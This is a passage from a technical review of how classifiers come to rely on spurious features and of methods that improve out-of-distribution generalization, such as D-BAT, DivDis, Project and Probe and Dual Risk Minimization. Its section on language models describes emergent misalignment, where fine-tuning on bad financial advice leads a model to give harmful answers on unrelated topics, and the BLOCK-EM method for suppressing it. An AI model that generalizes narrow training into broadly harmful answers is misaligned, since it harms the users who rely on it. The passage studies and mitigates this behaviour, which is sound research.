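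The best available measure is probably whether joining two representations lowers the loss of the best linear head, which Zhang and Bottou used to define information. On data from outside the training distribution, this test is unaffected by reordered, rescaled or useless features, and it would show no gain in the example with 100 features. Its results on images, where the joined features transferred better, are also the strongest evidence for the CKA penalty there.

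This test needs labeled data from another task or distribution, which a developer may not have during training. Its result also depends on which data the developer chooses, since features that help recognize CIFAR-100 classes may not help find tumors.

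## If many features are kept, what decides which ones the model uses?

A representation with many features usually includes spurious ones. If a spurious feature predicts the training labels as well as the core feature does, the training data cannot show which of the two the labels describe.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow (class A) stands on grass and every camel (class B) stands on sand.

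| Photograph | In the training data? | Class by animal | Class by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | A | A |
| Camel on sand | yes | B | B |
| Cow on sand | no | A | B |
| Camel on grass | no | B | A |

Both rules correctly classify every training image and every validation image from the same source. The labels would be the same whether the developer wanted to tell cows from camels or grassland from desert. Two more rules fit the labels, since A could mean "a cow and grass together" or "a cow or grass". In general, a flexible network could label n new images of the two missing kinds in any of 2ⁿ ways without making any training errors.

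More photographs of the same kind would not help, and a richer representation only adds more rules that fit the training data. Simplicity bias, the architecture and the pretraining determine which rule training settles on, but they don't reliably lead to the one the developer wants.

Lee and colleagues also cite a real case from a dataset of chest X-rays, where many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease, and then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

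Information about which features to use has to come from outside the original training set. Last-layer retraining gets it from balanced held-out data. Other methods use unlabeled images, a few labels from the new distribution, text descriptions, or examples of behavior to avoid.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Two methods from 2022 train several classifiers that all fit the labeled data but make different predictions on unlabeled images from the target distribution. The developer can then choose between them by labeling a few of those images. In the example above, the animal rule and the background rule would make different predictions on unlabeled photographs of cows on sand, and labeling one photograph would show which rule the developer wants.

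Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. It trains one model by ERM, and then trains another, h₂, to minimize

(1/N) [ Σ ℓ(h₂(x), y) + α Σ A(x̃) ], where A(x̃) = −log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ).

The first sum covers the N labeled training examples, and the second covers the unlabeled images x̃. p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities that x̃ belongs to class A. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two classes differ when one is drawn at random from each model's prediction. If p₁ is 0.95, the penalty A is 2.35 when p₂ is also 0.95, but only 0.10 when p₂ is 0.05.

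For a dataset structured like the cow and camel photographs, Pagliardini and colleagues proved that if the first model uses only one feature, the new model will use only the other. The proof requires unlabeled data that contain the missing combinations.

D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2% on colored digits where color always matched the class in training. The next table shows how much the source of the unlabeled images matters. For the two Dominoes datasets, "other" images pair the digits with classes that appear in neither the training nor the test data. For Camelyon17, the "other" images come from a different hospital than the test images.

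| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabeled test images | D-BAT, other unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Fashion | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On MNIST-CIFAR, where retraining the last layer had failed, encouraging disagreement on unlabeled images led the new network to learn about cars and trucks. This worked much less well when the unlabeled images showed frogs and cats instead.

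Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It trains one network with several heads at the same time, minimizing

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p̂ᵢ ‖ p).

L is the usual loss on the labeled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled images, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The last term keeps p̂ᵢ, the share of images that each head puts in each class, close to an expected share p. Without this term, a head could satisfy the objective by giving every unlabeled image the same label.

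DivDis trains its heads to make independent predictions because a head that always contradicts another relies on the same feature. With two equally common classes, the mutual information between two heads is 0.69 whether they always agree or always disagree.

The developer chooses a head by labeling the images on which the heads disagree most. The default is 16 labels, although one was enough on MNIST-CIFAR. Each training step takes about twice as much time and memory as an ERM step.

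On a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training images, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst group. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network did well on that group.

DivDis was weaker on the standard version of CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0% whether it was tuned by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy. Just Train Twice scored 81.1% when tuned by worst-group accuracy and 40.6% when tuned by average accuracy.

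### When disagreement is not enough

The two objectives work best with different unlabeled data. If every unlabeled animal stands on the wrong background, the animal rule and the background rule always disagree. This is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis penalizes it most. If half the backgrounds are wrong, the two rules are independent, which is ideal for DivDis. But on this data, D-BAT also pushes its models to disagree about ordinary cows on grass, where both rules should give the same answer.

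*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern on MNIST-CIFAR. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was wrong for every unlabeled image, and DivDis did best when it was wrong for half of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points. DivDis scored 82.4% on Waterbirds under nearly ideal conditions, because the unlabeled images came from the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced.

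Benoit and colleagues also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. For n unlabeled images with two classes, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data and are at most 50% accurate on these images, with any two agreeing on at most half of them. For example, if the correct labels for two images are (1, 1), the labelings (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) meet these accuracy and agreement conditions.

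In practice, the network's biases therefore have to make the correct rule one of the first that training finds. Results on Waterbirds and Office-Home depended heavily on the architecture and pretraining. Switching from the best pretrained model to the next best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and adding more classifier heads did not make up for this. With its second-best pretrained model on Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, even though the researchers always counted the best head.

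The best architecture can also depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues built a training set with two shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabeled images.

| Shortcut that is always wrong in the unlabeled data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
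| The one the ResNet-18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked well only when the unlabeled data contradicted the shortcut its first model had learned. A developer who doesn't know that shortcut cannot easily check this in advance.

### A few labels and a few directions

A developer who can label some target examples may not need unlabeled data. The obvious approach is to fit a new head on them, but a head with thousands of weights can easily overfit a few dozen examples. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, reduce the number of features first:

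1. Run the original training data, which are plentiful, through a frozen pretrained network.
2. Find the direction in its representation that best predicts the labels. Then find the best direction at right angles to it, and continue until there are d directions.
3. Fit a linear head on these d features using the labeled target examples.

They proved a bound on how much worse this head is than the best possible linear head for the target data. Apart from constants and a term that doesn't depend on d, the bound is

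‖w⋆ − Π_d w⋆‖ + √(d/M),

where w⋆ is the best head, Π_d projects it onto the d chosen directions, and M is the number of target examples. More directions shrink the first term, because they leave out less of what the target data require, but they increase the second. With 32 examples, √(d/M) is 0.35 for four directions and 5.7 for 1,024.

The table compares Project and Probe with a new head on all the frozen features.

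| Labels per class | Living17, all features | Living17, Project and Probe | FMoW, all features | FMoW, Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

The gains were mostly larger with fewer labels. The total number of labels used is higher than the number shown in the first column, because Chen and colleagues also used a labeled target validation set to choose d and the other settings.

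Orthogonal directions do not always separate a core feature from a shortcut. In the toy Waterbirds model, the core feature c and the shortcut s are each ±1. When they are equal on every training image, the direction of length 1 that best predicts the label weights them equally and computes 0.71(c + s). The direction orthogonal to it computes 0.71(c − s), which is zero on every training image. Any other feature that predicts the label even slightly would rank above this second direction, although a head needs it to tell c from s.

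Real features vary within each class, so the problem is less extreme in practice, but the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA are consistent with it. One direction worked best when the shortcut still held in the target data, while the method needed more directions and more labels when the target data came from the minority groups.

### Describing the core features in words

A developer may have no target data but still know what the classes mean. Li, Xie and colleagues use this knowledge to fine-tune CLIP in *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024). They asked GPT-4 to describe briefly how each class looks, leaving out its surroundings. For a cougar, the description was "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head."

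Changing an image's background affects its match with these descriptions less than its match with ordinary captions. For one photograph of a balance beam, changing the background lowered the match with the caption "An image of balance beam" by 29% and the match with the description by 2%. Changing the foreground instead raised the match with the caption by 8% and lowered the match with the description by 57%.

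Dual risk minimization (DRM) trains the model to minimize

R(θ) + λR_c(θ).

R is the ordinary loss, with the usual labels and captions. R_c uses the descriptions in place of the captions, and its labels are probabilities that depend on how clearly an image shows the described features. Before fine-tuning, the original CLIP model computes a match score ξ for every training image with the description of its own class. The probability of the correct class is then

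γ = (ξ − ξ_min) / (ξ_max − ξ_min),

where the minimum and maximum are over the training images of that class. The other classes share the remaining probability. At test time, DRM averages the predictions from captions and descriptions.

With the smallest of three CLIP models, DRM raised average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 60.2% to 63.2%, compared with the same training without R_c. It also raised the iWildCam score from 35.6 to 40.0 and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 41.3% to 45.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself fell by 0.6 points.

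The method needs no target data, even to choose λ, and only about 20% more computation. But someone must be able to describe the classes' core features in words that CLIP can match to images. The scores also need the rescaling in the formula for γ. Without it, a larger CLIP model's performance on shifted iWildCam data dropped from 49.2 to 24.2.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) also steers vision models toward meaningful concepts. On five out-of-distribution benchmarks, its method did better than earlier methods that control which parts of an image a model relies on. Guiding the model with detailed concepts worked better than using masks that only separate an object from its background. Robustness improved even on classes absent from fine-tuning.

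### Blocking features in a language model

With a language model, recognizing the wrong behavior may be easier than describing the right feature. For example, fine-tuning on incorrect financial advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow rule (give bad financial advice) and a broad one (give harmful answers).

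Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to change how a model generalizes by removing unwanted concept directions during fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, take a related approach, but penalize selected features instead of removing them:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model normally until it becomes misaligned. Use a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that changed most.
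2. Strengthen or weaken each of these features in both models. Keep those that can make the original model misaligned and the misaligned copy better behaved.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, with a penalty whenever a selected feature moves in the harmful direction.

The penalty is

λ E[ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² ],

where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model during training and zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model. The first sum covers features that became stronger in the misaligned copy, and the second covers those that became weaker.

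Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B using the financial advice data, then blocked them while fine-tuning on six other kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Emergent misalignment fell by an average of 93%. Performance on the narrow task fell by 4%, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 points. Blocking random features, or features chosen only because they had changed, reduced misalignment partially at best.

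These results come from a single pass over the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when the researchers froze all the layers after the blocked one, so changes to those layers were not necessary for its return. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce misalignment, and blocking these as well kept misalignment consistently lower.

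Redundancy seems to be the problem here. It protects a classifier when one core feature disappears, but it can also let training replace a blocked feature with an equivalent one.

### Keep everything, or only the core features?

Pagliardini and colleagues argue for learning many predictive features, because the training data cannot always show which ones will transfer. Li and colleagues object that not all pretrained features are robust, and that most robust fine-tuning methods do little to select which ones they preserve. In the Amazon ratings experiment by Roh and colleagues, averaging with the pretrained weights made predictions worse, which supports this objection.

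But focusing only on core features did not work best in Li and colleagues' own experiments. They fine-tuned a larger CLIP model on iWildCam with each part of their objective separately and with both together.

| Training objective | In-distribution score | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| Description loss only | 51.7 | 46.3 |
| Both | 61.8 | 49.2 |

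They explain this with a classifier that detects skis. When the skis are clearly visible, a snowy background adds little, and its absence can mislead the model. When the skis are hard to see, the snow is useful evidence. A feature can therefore be worth keeping even if it does not define the class.

Part of the advantage of using both losses comes from averaging two sets of predictions. When the jointly trained model used only the descriptions, it scored 47.2 out of distribution, less than one point above the model trained on descriptions alone. So the experiment is stronger evidence that combining the two kinds of prediction helps than that joint training produces a better representation.

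The two positions conflict less if one is about the representation and the other is about the head. A new head can reduce the weight on a spurious feature but cannot restore a missing core feature, so a developer who expects to get target data later has reason to keep uncertain features. However, Project and Probe shows that a head needs more labels to choose among more features.

If the model has to work before any target data arrive, a diverse representation gives the developer several plausible rules but no way to choose among them. Averaging the rules helps if their spurious features fail in different ways. Otherwise the developer needs some other knowledge of the task, such as a description of the core features, which takes little effort to write. The description can guide the predictions without requiring the network to delete the features it doesn't mention.
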